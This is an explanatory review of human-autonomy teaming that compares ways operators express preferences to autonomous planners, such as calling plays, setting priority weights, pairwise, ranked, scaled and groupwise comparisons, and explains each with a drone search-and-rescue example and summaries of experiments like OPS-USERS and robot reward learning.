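# Human-autonomy teaming: how operators give comparative feedback to the autonomous systems they work with

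## Operators, autonomous teammates and feedback by comparison

A human-autonomy team consists of at least one person and at least one autonomous system, each with its own role, who depend on each other to reach a common goal. The system may be a fleet of drones, a scheduling program or a robot arm. The operator is the person who directs, supervises or works beside it. Part of the operator's job is to tell the system what matters in the task. One way to do that is to give comparative feedback, which means saying which of two or more plans or behaviours is better, and sometimes by how much.

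Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, mostly examine operators who choose a plan for immediate use, while robot-learning researchers mostly use comparisons to teach a robot a lasting preference. To connect the two, suppose a rescue coordinator is looking for missing hikers with four search drones. Planning software divides the ground among the drones and proposes a new search plan whenever conditions change. The coordinator approves or rejects each plan, takes calls from witnesses and sends out the crews on foot.

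### What makes it a team

O'Neill's *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research* gives the criteria behind a review of 76 empirical studies. Later papers often cite the review for their definition of a human-autonomy team. Such a team has two or more members who work interdependently toward a common goal. At least one member is an autonomous agent with its own role and some degree of agency, meaning some latitude to decide and act without an instruction for every step.

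Agency is the hard criterion to apply because it comes in degrees. On the ten-level scale of automation common in the field, the cut-off is level five, where the system proposes a course of action unprompted and carries it out once a person approves. Below that level, software that gathers, narrows or suggests options when someone asks counts as ordinary automation. The rescue drones narrowly qualify as teammates because they propose plans without a request, they do a job that nobody else on the search does, and neither they nor the people they work with can find the hikers alone.

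*Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a pilot to contrast autonomous teammates with automation. An autopilot makes difficult stability decisions on which the pilot's life depends, yet the pilot sets a heading much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift. The same pilot would probably recoil if an autonomous drone replaced the trusted wingman, who flies the accompanying aircraft. The autopilot does a narrow job that the pilot can easily check, whereas with the drone the pilot has to give up some control and hope that both are tracking the same threats.

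As the field uses the terms, the coordinator is in charge of the drones whether they are described as supervised automation or as teammates. In supervisory control, as the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes it, a person sets the overall goals, watches whether the system is running normally and steps in when it is not. The same volume reports general agreement that a human should also be in charge of a human-AI team, for ethical and practical reasons. As the drones become more autonomous, they make more decisions between one approval and the next, and so can do more damage if they misunderstand the coordinator's priorities.

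The definition requires that people recognise the system as a team member, but O'Neill concedes that the studies did not always establish whether they did. A survey described by Lyons and colleagues gives reason to doubt it. Among workers who used technology they considered intelligent, only about a third regarded it as a teammate. Lyons and colleagues also define teaming more strictly. Besides agency and interdependence, they require communication, messages that make the machine's intent clear, and a shared mental model, which is a common understanding of the task and of who does what. The drones meet O'Neill's criteria on the facts given so far, but whether they meet these stricter ones depends on how well they and the coordinator can communicate.

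### Whether "teammate" is the right word

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks the word "teammate" does harm. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from *Human-Centered AI*, he writes that computers are not responsible participants, legally or morally, and that designers who think in terms of teammates tend to imitate people when they could exploit what computers do well. In one example from rescue work, a design team had a robot describe its video images to the operators in text messages, although the operators would have learned more, and faster, from the video itself. Shneiderman prefers the term "tele-bot" for a device under human control, and he counts drones as tele-bots even when they hover, follow waypoints and fly home by themselves.

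The National Academies volume considers this objection but keeps the word "team", which it defines by function. A soldier may rely heavily on a helmet or a map, but neither is a team member because neither has interdependent capabilities. A search dog can be a team member, as in Surfside, Florida, where people, dogs and drones searched together in interdependent roles after a condominium collapsed in 2021, and nobody required the dogs to search as humans would. The volume rejects the idea that "team" implies equal authority or responsibility, and it grants that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of effective teammates. McNeese's *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming* answers critics in much the same way, arguing that an AI teammate "does not imply humanness" and that behaving differently from a human does not automatically make it a tool.

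There is no real disagreement about responsibility here, since the committee also holds humans accountable. Shneiderman's text-messaging robot shows a drawback of the teammate metaphor, but only for designers who take "teammate" to mean "like a person", which the functional definition does not require. Bruni et al., who build such systems professionally, call the tool-or-teammate debate "quite sterile" and propose the term "sidekick".

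The label causes more problems when researchers pool evidence. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers by features such as who leads and how the members depend on each other, and found five main types of team under the same name. In one paper, a person and a face-recognition system decide whom to let into a building. In another, two people and an AI photograph targets from the air. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) notes of these results that nearly half of the studies concern an "assistant" that acts only after its user has initiated the work. Such a system is hard to reconcile with O'Neill's requirement of agency.

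Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, reached a similar conclusion after reading 86 papers in full. Of 74 that had looked like core evidence from their titles and abstracts, they no longer counted 36 as core after the full reading. Vocabulary was a poor guide to the kind of team studied, since 14 of the 27 studies of one person with one AI used the language of teams or collaboration, as did 20 of the 23 studies of several human peers. Shi and colleagues chose the papers to expose such differences, so the proportions do not describe the whole literature. Still, a finding about trust between one person and one adviser may not apply to a rescue crew.

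The narrow focus of the literature is partly useful for studying comparative feedback. In 18 of the studies that Hughes and Habli examined, the human's role was to accept or reject a recommendation and make the final decision, which is close to what the coordinator does with a search plan. The humans managed in 20 studies and advised in 4, while the AI managed in 2 and advised in 32. The literature therefore contains a lot of evidence about people judging a machine's output, but much less about what the machine should learn from their judgements.

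### Why operators have to state their priorities

A planner searches for the plan that scores best under a rule its designers wrote. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012), Clare, Cummings and colleagues explain that this rule covers only quantities the designers could measure and thought critical, and that it fixes in advance how much each one counts. The planner is fast and far better than a person at coordinating many vehicles, but it is brittle. When priorities shift mid-mission, it keeps optimising for the old ones.

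A longer rule would not solve this problem. Clare and colleagues cite the builders of a scheduler for the US Air Force's satellite control network, which had to recommend schedules even when none could satisfy every request. The users picked the least bad schedule and then altered it. The builders concluded that nobody could easily program the users' full criteria in advance, because the users probably did not weigh things in a simple additive way and because they relied on some information the software did not have. The rescue coordinator may also learn things that affect which plan is best but are not in the drones' data, such as a witness's report that one of the hikers is diabetic or a crew leader's remark that the fog usually comes down by four.

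In an experiment by Forest and colleagues, which Clare and colleagues also describe, operators applied their own criteria. Six participants planned missions for several unmanned aircraft, with instructions that encouraged them to maximise the value of the targets and keep the mission short. Some interfaces also let them change the weight the planner gave to five factors, including risk and distance. The best plans in terms of target value and time alone came from an interface that did not let participants change these weights. Yet participants rated the interface with the most control highest, and said in interviews that they had set their own tolerance for risk.

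The experiment had only six participants, so it cannot settle much. They may have seen dangers that the official measure left out, or they may have replaced their commander's priorities with their own and got worse plans as a result. Either way, the experiment shows a limit of every feedback method, which is that it conveys what the operator wants, even when the operator wants the wrong thing.

Lyons and colleagues quote an earlier judgement that the limiting factor in work between people and software agents had become the user's ability or willingness to communicate what they want. Fixed rules work worst in open-ended missions, where nobody can specify all the parameters beforehand, and Lyons and colleagues suggest that human-autonomy teams may be most necessary in these missions.

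### Objective, features and weights

A system scores plans by a rule called its objective, known in robot-learning papers as a reward function. The measurable properties of a plan that enter the objective are its features, and each feature has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts.

Suppose that the drones' software measures two features, each on a scale from 0 to 1 on which higher is better. One is the share of the search area that the plan covers. The other is the battery reserve that the drones will have left at the end. The software offers the coordinator two plans:

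| | Ground covered | Battery reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Plan B | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Plan A searches most of the area and leaves the drones nearly spent. Plan B searches about half of it and keeps them ready for a second flight. The simplest objective adds the features up after multiplying each by its weight:

score = (weight on coverage × ground covered) + (weight on reserve × battery reserve)

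A large weight on coverage favours plan A, and a large weight on reserve favours plan B. Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, so doubling both does not change the order. The coordinator's answer is informative because neither plan is better on both features. If plan A had covered more ground and also saved more battery, almost anyone would have picked it, and the software would have learned almost nothing about the weights.

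The formula gives every step of battery reserve the same value, but a coordinator probably cares far more about the last few minutes of flight than about the difference between a full battery and a nearly full one. The formula also has no term for the diabetic hiker. If the coordinator prefers plan A because it passes over the hut where that hiker might shelter, no setting of the two weights can represent that reason, and software that uses only these features will attribute the choice to coverage.

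Comparing plans spares the coordinator from having to set the weights by hand. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a Stanford thesis on teaching robots by comparison, starts from the observation that writing a good reward function for a complex task is extremely hard. A common alternative is demonstration, in which a person performs the task and the robot infers the objective. But people often demonstrate badly, because the robot is awkward to steer or has too many joints, or because the task demands too much of them. The coordinator cannot fly four drones at once to show what a good search looks like. Looking at two finished plans and picking one is easier. However, Bıyık stresses that each answer carries only a little information, so the system may need many of them.

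### Choosing a plan now and teaching a preference

When the coordinator picks plan B, the choice can determine what the drones do in the next hour and have no effect after that. Or the software can use the choice as evidence about the weights, which then affects the plans it proposes tomorrow and on the next search.

The simulation that Clare and colleagues used is typical of human-factors work. One operator supervised several unmanned vehicles while an automated planner recommended schedules, and the operator accepted, rejected or modified each one. Accepting or rejecting a single schedule is an incomplete comparison, because a rejection shows that the operator thinks something else would be better but not what. During the mission, operators could also change which quantities the planner optimised. This goes further than approving a plan because it affects every later schedule until the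 operator changes the setting again, but the operator still has to state the priority explicitly.

Bıyık works on the second job. The robot shows a person alternative trajectories, or complete movements, and asks which one they prefer. It infers a reward function from the answers and can apply it to situations the person never saw. The inference needs a choice model, a formula that links what people prefer to what they pick.

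Problems arise when a system mistakes an order for a lesson, or a lesson for an order. Suppose the coordinator chooses plan B to save battery, because a storm is due and the drones will have to fly again before it arrives. That is a sound order for tonight, but if the software treats it as a lasting preference, it may go on saving battery on calm days when the hikers need every drone in the air. A system that makes the opposite mistake and never learns from its operator's choices will offer the same unwanted plan on every search, and the coordinator will have to reject it each time. Robot-learning methods have been prone to the first mistake. Lyons and colleagues note that most work on inferring a person's reward function from behaviour assumes that the person's preferences stay the same, which does not hold in a changing mission.

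Choosing a plan for tonight's search and teaching the software a preference also call for different tests. Researchers can judge the choice by how the search went, or by whether the coordinator rejected a plan that was faulty. To judge whether the software has learned a preference, they have to show the coordinator new pairs of plans and check whether the software predicts the coordinator's answers.

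## Choosing how the operator will express preferences

Besides comparing two search plans, the rescue coordinator could express preferences by ordering a ready-made manoeuvre, setting the planner's priorities by hand, flying a drone as an example, redrawing part of a plan or scoring the plan out of ten. Some of these methods take seconds but teach the software nothing, while others take an afternoon but give it an objective it can use for months.

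### Calling a play

A play is a predefined pattern of action for one or more vehicles, which the operator calls by name. The idea comes from team sports, where a coach calls a play and the players work out the details among themselves. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes Playbook, which lets operators of unmanned military vehicles call plays in the same way.

In Miller's main example, a mission leader picks "Airfield Denial" from a menu. The leader and the planning software share a model of the task, so the leader does not have to explain that the mission includes an approach, an attack and a return. The leader supplies a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, and can then press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to the planner. Five selections can be enough to produce a workable plan for several aircraft. A leader who wants more control can open the approach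 and decide, for example, whether the aircraft fly in formation or spread out. If no plan can satisfy the instructions, perhaps because the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the planner reports the problem.

Without plays, the operator may have to place waypoints by hand for every vehicle. Aldridge, Errico and colleagues describe a four-robot pilot study in which one of the two control modes worked this way, in *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics*. In the experiments reported in *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005), people played capture the flag with up to eight simulated robots, using plays, waypoints or both, and the flexible interface improved performance.

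Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, report that plays let operators manage a dozen simulated vehicles effectively while defending a base. Once the operator calls a play, the software finds a route that avoids no-fly zones. According to *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, the software also warns the operator if a vehicle will be late. Frost, Calhoun and colleagues (2019) added icons that appear after someone reports an event in the chat, so the operator can quickly find the right response.

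A play is an order for the present mission, and the software can't learn from it why the operator chose it. Designers do most of the work, because they have to build the plays in advance, and the method fails when no play fits. Miller's prototype did not yet allow operators to define new top-level plays, and Clare and colleagues suspected that a fixed menu would be too limiting for complex and uncertain missions. The coordinator could call "search the valley" in a second, but probably no one has written a play for finding a diabetic hiker in a valley when fog is due at four.

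### Setting priorities by hand

Miller also describes policies, a more abstract kind of instruction for supervisors who have no single goal in mind or who must give orders long before they know the circumstances. A policy is a set of rules that each assign a value to a situation. The software compares two possible decisions by checking which rules each outcome would satisfy and what values those rules assign. One such system allocated communications bandwidth on a battlefield according to the commander's priorities.

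This is close to setting the weights in an objective directly, which leaves the planner nothing to infer. However, people do not naturally think in weights. Clare and colleagues cite a study in which operators planning routes for several drones thought more about their tactical goals than about numerical optimisation. Clare and colleagues also worried about anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a starting number. So they let operators change a planner's priorities mid-mission only by turning them "on" or "off".

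In their test bed, OPS-USERS, one operator in a simulated command centre supervised two unmanned aircraft, an unmanned boat and an armed unmanned aircraft. The operator searched for targets, identified and tracked them, and approved every missile launch. Operators created tasks, such as searching a particular area, but could not steer individual vehicles. The vehicles bid for the tasks, and each task went to the vehicle whose plan it improved most.

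When the planner found a schedule that it scored at least 5 per cent better than the current one, a button flashed green and a sound played. The button opened the schedule comparison tool, which displayed three schedules side by side as geometric shapes: the current one in grey, the planner's proposal in green and a working copy in blue. Each shape showed how much of the map the vehicles would search and what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they would take on. The operator could also drag a left-out task into the working copy to see the effect of adding it. If the planner could fit the task in, it rebuilt the schedule and the blue shape changed.

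In the experiment, some operators could also use this tool to change the planner's objective. The planner could score schedules on five quantities: area covered, search tasks assigned, targets tracked, hostile targets destroyed and fuel efficiency. Selecting a quantity set its weight to 1.0, and deselecting it lowered the weight to 0.05, so that it still counted a little. For hostile targets destroyed, deselecting lowered the weight to 0, so that the planner would not schedule attacks without the operator's permission.

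Thirty people took part, in three groups of ten. Most were students, and only one had military experience. The first group had a fixed objective that favoured assigning as many tasks as possible, weighted by priority, and reaching them quickly. The second group could select one of the five quantities at a time. The third could tick any combination, and the planner treated all the ticked quantities as equally important. Everyone ran two 20-minute missions. In one, the orders stayed the same. In the other, they changed every five minutes, for example from finding new targets without destroying any to keeping a close track on every target already found.

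Clare and colleagues found that control over the priorities made no significant difference to any of their measures of overall mission performance: area searched, targets found, time spent tracking targets and hostile targets destroyed. It did improve situation awareness, which is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next. Operators who could tick several priorities answered questions about the mission more accurately than the other two groups, although one of those differences was just short of statistical significance. Both groups with control over priorities were better than the fixed-objective group at relabelling unknown targets when new intelligence showed whose side they were on.

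The extra control did not measurably increase the operators' workload. The groups were busy for similar shares of the mission, rated themselves about equally busy and spent similar amounts of time in the comparison tool. In the mission with changing orders, the group with several priorities responded significantly faster than the fixed-objective group to two chat questions, which suggests that they had some attention to spare. But the other two reaction-time tests in that mission showed no significant difference, and neither did any in the mission with constant orders.

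Operators who could tick several priorities rated their own performance and confidence highest. But they were no more satisfied with the planner's schedules than the other operators were, and one complained of having to "trick it into doing things".

Limiting operators to one priority at a time had mixed effects. That group found the most targets in the first five minutes of the mission with changing orders, when finding targets was the main order. Clare had predicted in an earlier thesis on the experiment, *Dynamic human-computer collaboration in real-time unmanned vehicle scheduling*, that matching the planner's objective to the operator's would reduce the mental steps needed to judge a plan, and it probably did when there was a single clear goal. When the orders contained two or three priorities, these operators had to keep switching. They changed the objective about 28 times per mission,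 compared with 12 for the group that could select several priorities, and four of the ten complained about the restriction in writing. The only three operators who destroyed a target while their orders forbade it were also in this group. Clare and colleagues think the constant switching made such errors more likely, which is plausible, but three people are too few to establish it.

The lack of a performance difference is hard to interpret. With ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Clare and colleagues leave open whether the operators set the weights any better than the designers had. The conditions also favoured setting priorities by hand, because the five quantities closely matched the measures the operators knew they would be judged on.

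### Demonstrating, correcting and rating

A demonstration gives the software more information than any other form of feedback because, as Bıyık points out, the robot observes what the person does at every moment. A skilled pilot could fly one drone along a ridge to show how close to the trees the drones may fly. If the coordinator tried this and flew jerkily, software that assumes demonstrations are nearly optimal would infer that the coordinator prefers jerky flight.

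To correct a plan, the operator changes the part that is wrong, perhaps by dragging a route on a map or pushing a robot's arm off its course. In OPS-USERS a correction affected only the mission in progress, but a learning system can use it as evidence that the new plan is better than the old one. The correction is then a comparison in which the operator has supplied one of the alternatives. Correcting a plan is harder than choosing between two finished ones, because the operator has to know what a better plan looks like and how to make it. A correction can also be ambiguous. If the coordinator drags a route away from a cliff, the new route may also be shorter and use less battery, and one correction doesn't show which of these changes the coordinator wanted.

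A rating judges one plan on its own, with a number or a category such as "poor", "fair" or "good". Bıyık combines ratings with comparisons, because the software can't learn from a choice between two bad plans that both are bad. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) describes a more detailed kind of rating, reward sketching, in which a person moves a slider continuously to show how close the robot is to its goal. This requires the person to score separate parts of a movement. Any rating also depends on the person keeping a steady standard. A coordinator who gives the first plan nine out of ten has little room left to score a much better one, and may grow stricter as the night goes on.

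### Picking one of two plans

A query is a request for the operator to compare alternatives. In the simplest kind, the operator chooses the better of two plans. In the rescue example, plan A scores 0.4 higher than plan B on ground covered and 0.5 lower on battery reserve, so choosing plan A implies that coverage counts for more than 1.25 times as much as reserve. That choice alone does not show whether the right figure is 1.3 or 13.

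According to Wilde and colleagues, each answer to a pairwise comparison gives at most one bit of information, the amount in a single yes or no. Teaching by pairwise comparison is therefore slow. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of over 700 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to walk forward.

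An operator making an immediate decision may need to compare only one pair of options. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) proposes a fighter-cockpit interface in which the pilot sets priorities for the accompanying drones, then chooses between plans when the planner cannot identify a clearly better one. For example, one plan might offer a better chance of success while the other puts fewer drones at risk. Ernst and colleagues designed the interface with fighter pilots but had not yet evaluated it with them.

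Pairwise comparisons work badly when the two plans are almost equally good. The operator still has to pick one, and the software may record a nearly arbitrary choice as a preference. An "about equal" button removes much of this noise. If the coordinator presses it for plans A and B, the software can infer that the ratio between the weights is roughly 1.25, which can be more informative than a forced choice. The button is easy to add, but operators may also press it because they cannot see the difference between the plans or because they are distracted.

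### Picking the best of several, or ranking them

Each answer gives the software more information when the query includes more plans. If the coordinator picks the best of four plans, the software learns that the coordinator prefers that plan to each of the other three, but not how those three compare with each other. A full ranking shows which plan the coordinator prefers in all six pairs. The number of possible answers sets an upper limit on the information: two bits for picking the best of four, and about 4.6 bits for a ranking, because four plans have 24 possible orders.

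The drawback of offering four plans is that the operator has to examine them all and keep them in mind. Picking the best suits a coordinator who needs a plan for tonight anyway. Ranking the three rejected plans is wasted effort unless the software will learn from the order.

An experiment on beliefs about locations, rather than preferences, suggests that people find ranking easy. In *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication*, Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2025) asked 28 people at the US Naval Research Laboratory to tell an imaginary office robot where it would probably find an umbrella and a colleague's bag. As with preferences, people can express such beliefs by ranking the options or by giving exact numbers.

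Each participant used three interfaces to indicate where an object was likely to be. In the ranking interface, they marked places on a map and sorted them from most to least likely. In the precision interface, they set a probability for each place with a slider. In the painting interface, they brushed a heat map over the floor plan, making more likely places brighter. Porfirio and colleagues then simulated a robot that searched for the objects using each person's input.

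| Average result | Ranking | Precise numbers | Painting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability score, out of 100 | 76.4 | 66.6 | 65.4 |
| Time taken, in seconds | 109 | 152 | 141 |
| Errors in the order of places | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Steps the simulated robot needed | 40.3 | 32.3 | 31.3 |

Ranking was significantly faster, more usable and less mentally demanding than giving precise numbers, and it conveyed the order of the places about as accurately. Painting produced significantly more errors in the order than either of the other two. The robot still did as well with the painted maps as with precise numbers, perhaps because a smear of paint also led it to search the surrounding area. It took longest with the rankings, but its times did not differ significantly between any two interfaces.

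The simulation was not a fair test of precise numbers, though, because the robot searched places from most to least likely and ignored the sizes of the probabilities. A planner that weighed a likely but distant room against a less likely one next door would need the sizes too. The participants could also see the correct likelihoods throughout, so the experiment measured how well each interface let people pass on what they knew. An operator with only a vague idea of the probabilities might find precise numbers even harder to give.

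### Saying how much better one plan is

In a scaled comparison, the operator sees two plans and moves a slider towards the better one, further for a stronger preference. Wilde and colleagues model an error-free answer about plans P and Q as follows:

slider position = (score of P − score of Q) / (α × largest possible difference in score)

The slider's position ranges from −1, a strong preference for Q, to 1, a strong preference for P. Some people push the slider to the end sooner than others, and the number α, which is above 0 and at most 1, accounts for this. Someone with an α of 0.5 pushes it to the end when the difference between P and Q reaches half the largest possible difference, which is the gap between the best and worst plans by that person's own weights. The software estimates α together with the weights.

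Wilde and colleagues prove that, if people made no errors, slider answers would never lead to a larger worst-case mistake than forced choices on the same queries. They also simulated drivers with known weights. After 20 well-chosen queries, the learned weights matched the true ones with a score of 0.86 for sliders and 0.77 for a three-way choice that included "about equal", where 1 is a perfect match.

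Two experiments then tested the methods with real people, who taught a one-armed robot to serve them a drink. The robot's movements differed in the choice of drink, the orientation of a pan in front of the robot, the route past the pan, the height of the arm and the speed. Each person answered ten queries with each method online. In the first experiment, 18 people compared the slider with the three-way choice on random queries. In the second, 14 people did the same with queries that the software selected to be informative.

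In both experiments, the software predicted a person's responses to new queries significantly better after ten slider answers than after ten three-way choices. People found the three-way choice significantly easier, though. They also did not rate the slider as significantly more expressive, which surprised Wilde and colleagues, who had designed it to let people express more. Finally, each person watched the robot perform the movement that best fitted what the software had learned, and their ratings of these movements did not differ significantly between the two methods.

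Wilde and colleagues conclude that the improvement in learning outweighs the small loss of ease. That is reasonable if the aim is an accurate model of what someone wants, but these experiments give no reason to prefer the slider if the robot only needs to serve the drink acceptably. A planner may pick the same best movement under slightly different weights, so the extra accuracy can make no visible difference on a simple task. The new queries in the main analysis were also slider queries, which may have favoured the software trained on sliders. People positioned the slider less precisely than the simulated drivers did. Based on pilot trials, Wilde and colleagues set the typical random error at 0.35 for people, compared with 0.1 in the simulation.

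### Comparing whole groups

With groupwise comparison, one answer can cover many plans. Kompatscher and colleagues built an interface for training simulated robots by trial and error. A circular chart places similar recent attempts by the robot next to each other. The user clicks on two clusters, watches the videos in each, removes any that do not belong and picks the better group. The software then turns this answer into pairs. Groups of five and eight videos could yield 40 pairs, but the software uses only eight, enough to include every video at least once. It uses fewer because training on all possible pairs often left the robot stuck in mediocre behaviour.

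Ten people with experience in this kind of training taught a one-legged robot to move to the right, using the interface for 21 minutes and an ordinary pairwise one for the same time. Groupwise comparison produced 86.7 per cent more preferences, and 10.8 per cent of them were wrong, against 12.8 per cent with pairwise comparison. The resulting robots earned about 61 per cent more reward on average, although Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim statistical significance with so few people. The participants rated the new interface more efficient and useful but harder to use, and the one who trained the best robot called it more cognitively demanding.

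The number of preferences somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because eight pairs from one judgement are not eight separate judgements. When Kompatscher and colleagues simulated every method with the same number of preferences, groups selected by the software led to worse robots than ordinary pairs did. Groups selected by a simulated user led to the best robots, though their lead over pairs was not significant. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from letting a person look over the whole range of behaviour and choose what to compare. However, the simulated user had an unfair advantage, because it had access to the true quality of each movement.

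Kompatscher and colleagues recommend fewer than 200 movements per round and a well-trained user who can concentrate. These conditions rule out a coordinator in the middle of a search, but they might suit an engineer preparing the drones for next season.

### Comparing along named qualities and in words

Even in a groupwise comparison, the operator has to give one overall verdict, which can be hard. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that serves toast. In one attempt it picks up the toast with its gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic. In another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. The paper's method lets people name the qualities that matter to them, such as hygiene or carefulness, and say which attempt is better on each.

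A single model then learns to score a movement on any quality described in text, so "speed" and "fast" do not need separate models. The robot trains on both good and bad attempts, each labeled with its scores. Afterwards, a user can ask for a different mix of scores without retraining the robot.

On four tasks with a real robot, including folding shorts and setting a table, this method beat the next best by 38 percentage points on average. The results in simulation were more mixed. In a task that involved rearranging objects, the robot succeeded 84 per cent of the time with named qualities and 79 per cent with the same number of overall comparisons, a difference within the margin of error. In another task, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, although its training data contained only slow examples for that peg and fast ones for the left. It learned to combine speed with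 the right-hand peg when given named qualities, but not when given overall comparisons.

For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs of attempts and gave more than 1,400 judgements, about five per pair, under 41 labels. Each judgement was about 50 per cent faster than an overall verdict, because people could judge several qualities after watching the videos once, but five judgements still take longer than one overall verdict. Someone also has to decide which scores to ask the robot for, and the trained robot responds only to a fixed set of qualities.

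The main advantage is that designers do not have to foresee what people will care about. In the shorts task, the judgements first concerned whether the robot made each fold, and later concerned wrinkles and alignment. The rescue coordinator could add "passes close to the huts" as a quality, but the software could learn to score it only if its data included the huts' positions.

People can also put the comparison into words. Torne and colleagues describe a method by Hirota and colleagues (2025) that learns to match comparative phrases with differences between robot movements. They also discuss a method by Hwang and colleagues (2026) that lets people add a reason, in their own words, to an ordinary choice. Both methods use the words to improve a single overall score. "Plan A, because it passes the hut" takes little longer to say than "plan A", and it could keep the software from attributing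 the choice to coverage.

### Matching the form to the job

None of these experiments compared every form on the same task, so the matches below rest partly on judgement. They assume that a coordinator can spare a few seconds at a time during a search, while someone teaching the software between searches can spare an hour.

| Form of feedback | Time pressure it tolerates | What the operator must be able to do | Preference it suits |
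|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a play | High | Remember which plays exist and what they do | A familiar manoeuvre for this mission |
| Setting priorities | Fairly high with on/off switches, low with exact weights | Foresee how each priority will change the plan | Changing orders that the planner's existing features cover |
| Demonstrating | Low | Perform the task well | A way of moving that is hard to describe |
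| Correcting | Moderate | Spot a fault and know how to fix it | One specific change to a mostly good plan |
| Rating | Moderate | Keep a steady standard | Whether a plan is good enough at all |
| Picking one of two, with "about equal" | High for one query, low for a long series | Understand the mission | An immediate choice, or a lasting preference built up over many answers |
| Picking the best of several | Moderate | Take in several plans at once | An immediate choice among distinct options |
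| Ranking | Fairly low | Take in several plans and sort them all | A lasting preference where the order matters more than the size of the gaps |
| Scaled comparison | Low | Use a slider consistently | A lasting trade-off where the strength of preference matters |
| Groupwise comparison | Low | Concentrate, after some training | A general style of behaviour, taught from many examples |
| Named qualities | Low | Put into words what is good or bad about a plan | Conflicting priorities, or ones the designers did not foresee |
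| A choice with a reason | Fairly high if the operator can speak it | Know and state the reason | A choice that the software would otherwise misread |

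## Showing the operator plans to compare

A coordinator who has to pick one of two search plans needs to see how the plans differ, why the planner proposed them, what outcome is predicted for each and how certain those predictions are. If the display leaves out something important, the coordinator may approve a bad plan, and software that learns from the choice will learn from a mistake. But every extra item takes time to read, and in some experiments extra items made operators' choices worse.

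### Alternatives that differ

A planner that lists its highest-scoring plans may offer nearly identical plans. The runner-up to plan A could be plan A with one drone's route moved fifty metres, covering 89% of the ground instead of 90%. The coordinator would spend time comparing the two without having a real choice.

One remedy, known as modelling to generate alternatives, is to look for a small set of plans that all achieve the goal but differ in other respects. If a vehicle has to reach a place within 20 minutes, one plan might save fuel, another might keep the vehicle hidden and a third might spare it wear. The operator can then see what each advantage costs. (A system that wants to learn the operator's weights may prefer other plans, chosen for what the answer would teach it.)

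*Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes how operators of the IMPACT control station for base defence choose between plans. When the operator calls a play in response to suspicious activity, such as an intrusion along the shoreline, the planner picks suitable aircraft, boats or ground vehicles, and machine-learning software monitors progress. The operator can adjust the plan or choose an option other than the one the planner recommends. The operator cannot see the planner's reasoning but can compare the options' results graphically, including fuel consumption and time to target.

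### Eight plans on parallel axes

US Air Force researchers tested a graphic for comparing plans, the Vehicle Comparison Tool, with up to eight plans. Its four parallel axes show the quality of the result, the time taken, the fuel used and the chance that the enemy detects the vehicle. Each plan is a coloured line that crosses every axis at the plan's value, so an operator can see at once, for example, whether the plan with the highest quality also burns the most fuel. Unlike the schedule comparison tool in OPS-USERS, which drew each schedule as a separate shape, it puts all the plans on the same scales.

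The researchers first compared four versions of the display, which showed only the highest-quality plan, the four highest-quality plans, the best plan on each of the four measures, or all eight plans. Showing a single plan worked worst, but none of the other three versions was clearly best. The experiment therefore did not settle whether four contrasting plans are better than the four that score highest on quality alone. Participants had unlimited time and could look up the details of all eight plans in every version, which may have hidden any difference.

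In a second experiment, twelve employees at an Air Force base had 30 seconds for each choice. They saw one, four or eight plans, ranked by one of two software agents. The participants knew that one agent used all four measures and the other left out the chance of detection.

Operators chose fastest when they saw four plans and slowest when they saw one. A single plan gave them less to read, but they kept hovering over the display to find out what the alternatives were. They also rated their workload highest with one plan. With the agent that ignored detection, they scored lower when they saw one plan than when they saw four. Choosing from eight plans took about three seconds longer than choosing from four, which would rarely matter in practice. But with the more thorough agent, eight plans led to more detections than one or four, perhaps because of clutter.

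Seven participants preferred seeing four plans, four preferred seeing eight, and one wanted four from the thorough agent and eight from the less thorough one. When participants could choose the view themselves, they picked four plans more often with the thorough agent and eight more often with the other. This makes sense because an agent that considers less is more likely to leave a good plan off its shortlist.

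Participants chose the agent's top recommendation in only about 35 per cent of tasks. Several thought the agent gave fuel too much weight. Participants could see the trade-offs between the plans but not how the agent weighed the measures, which many wanted to know. The experiment had twelve participants, who had no other work to do at the same time, so it does not show whether a busy operator would be better off with one plan.

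### Choosing a mission plan in the cockpit

The fighter cockpit that Ernst and colleagues propose needs a different kind of display, because a mission plan has far more than four properties. With help from military pilots, they sorted these properties into five levels of detail. The top level shows the mission's expected success rate. The second separates how well the plan meets the objectives from how risky it is. The third breaks these down into items such as timing, use of resources and danger to the drones. The lowest two include details such as flight performance and the state of the engines. The top three levels are always on the screen, and the pilot can open the rest by clicking an icon.

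In one example, a missile system appears near the runway of an airfield that the drones are about to attack. The planner proposes two new plans, and the display puts them next to the current plan, with the same bars and icons for all three. Grey icons mean no problem, yellow ones a moderate problem and red ones a serious problem. The map shows which drone attacks which target, in blue for plan A and in brown for plan B.

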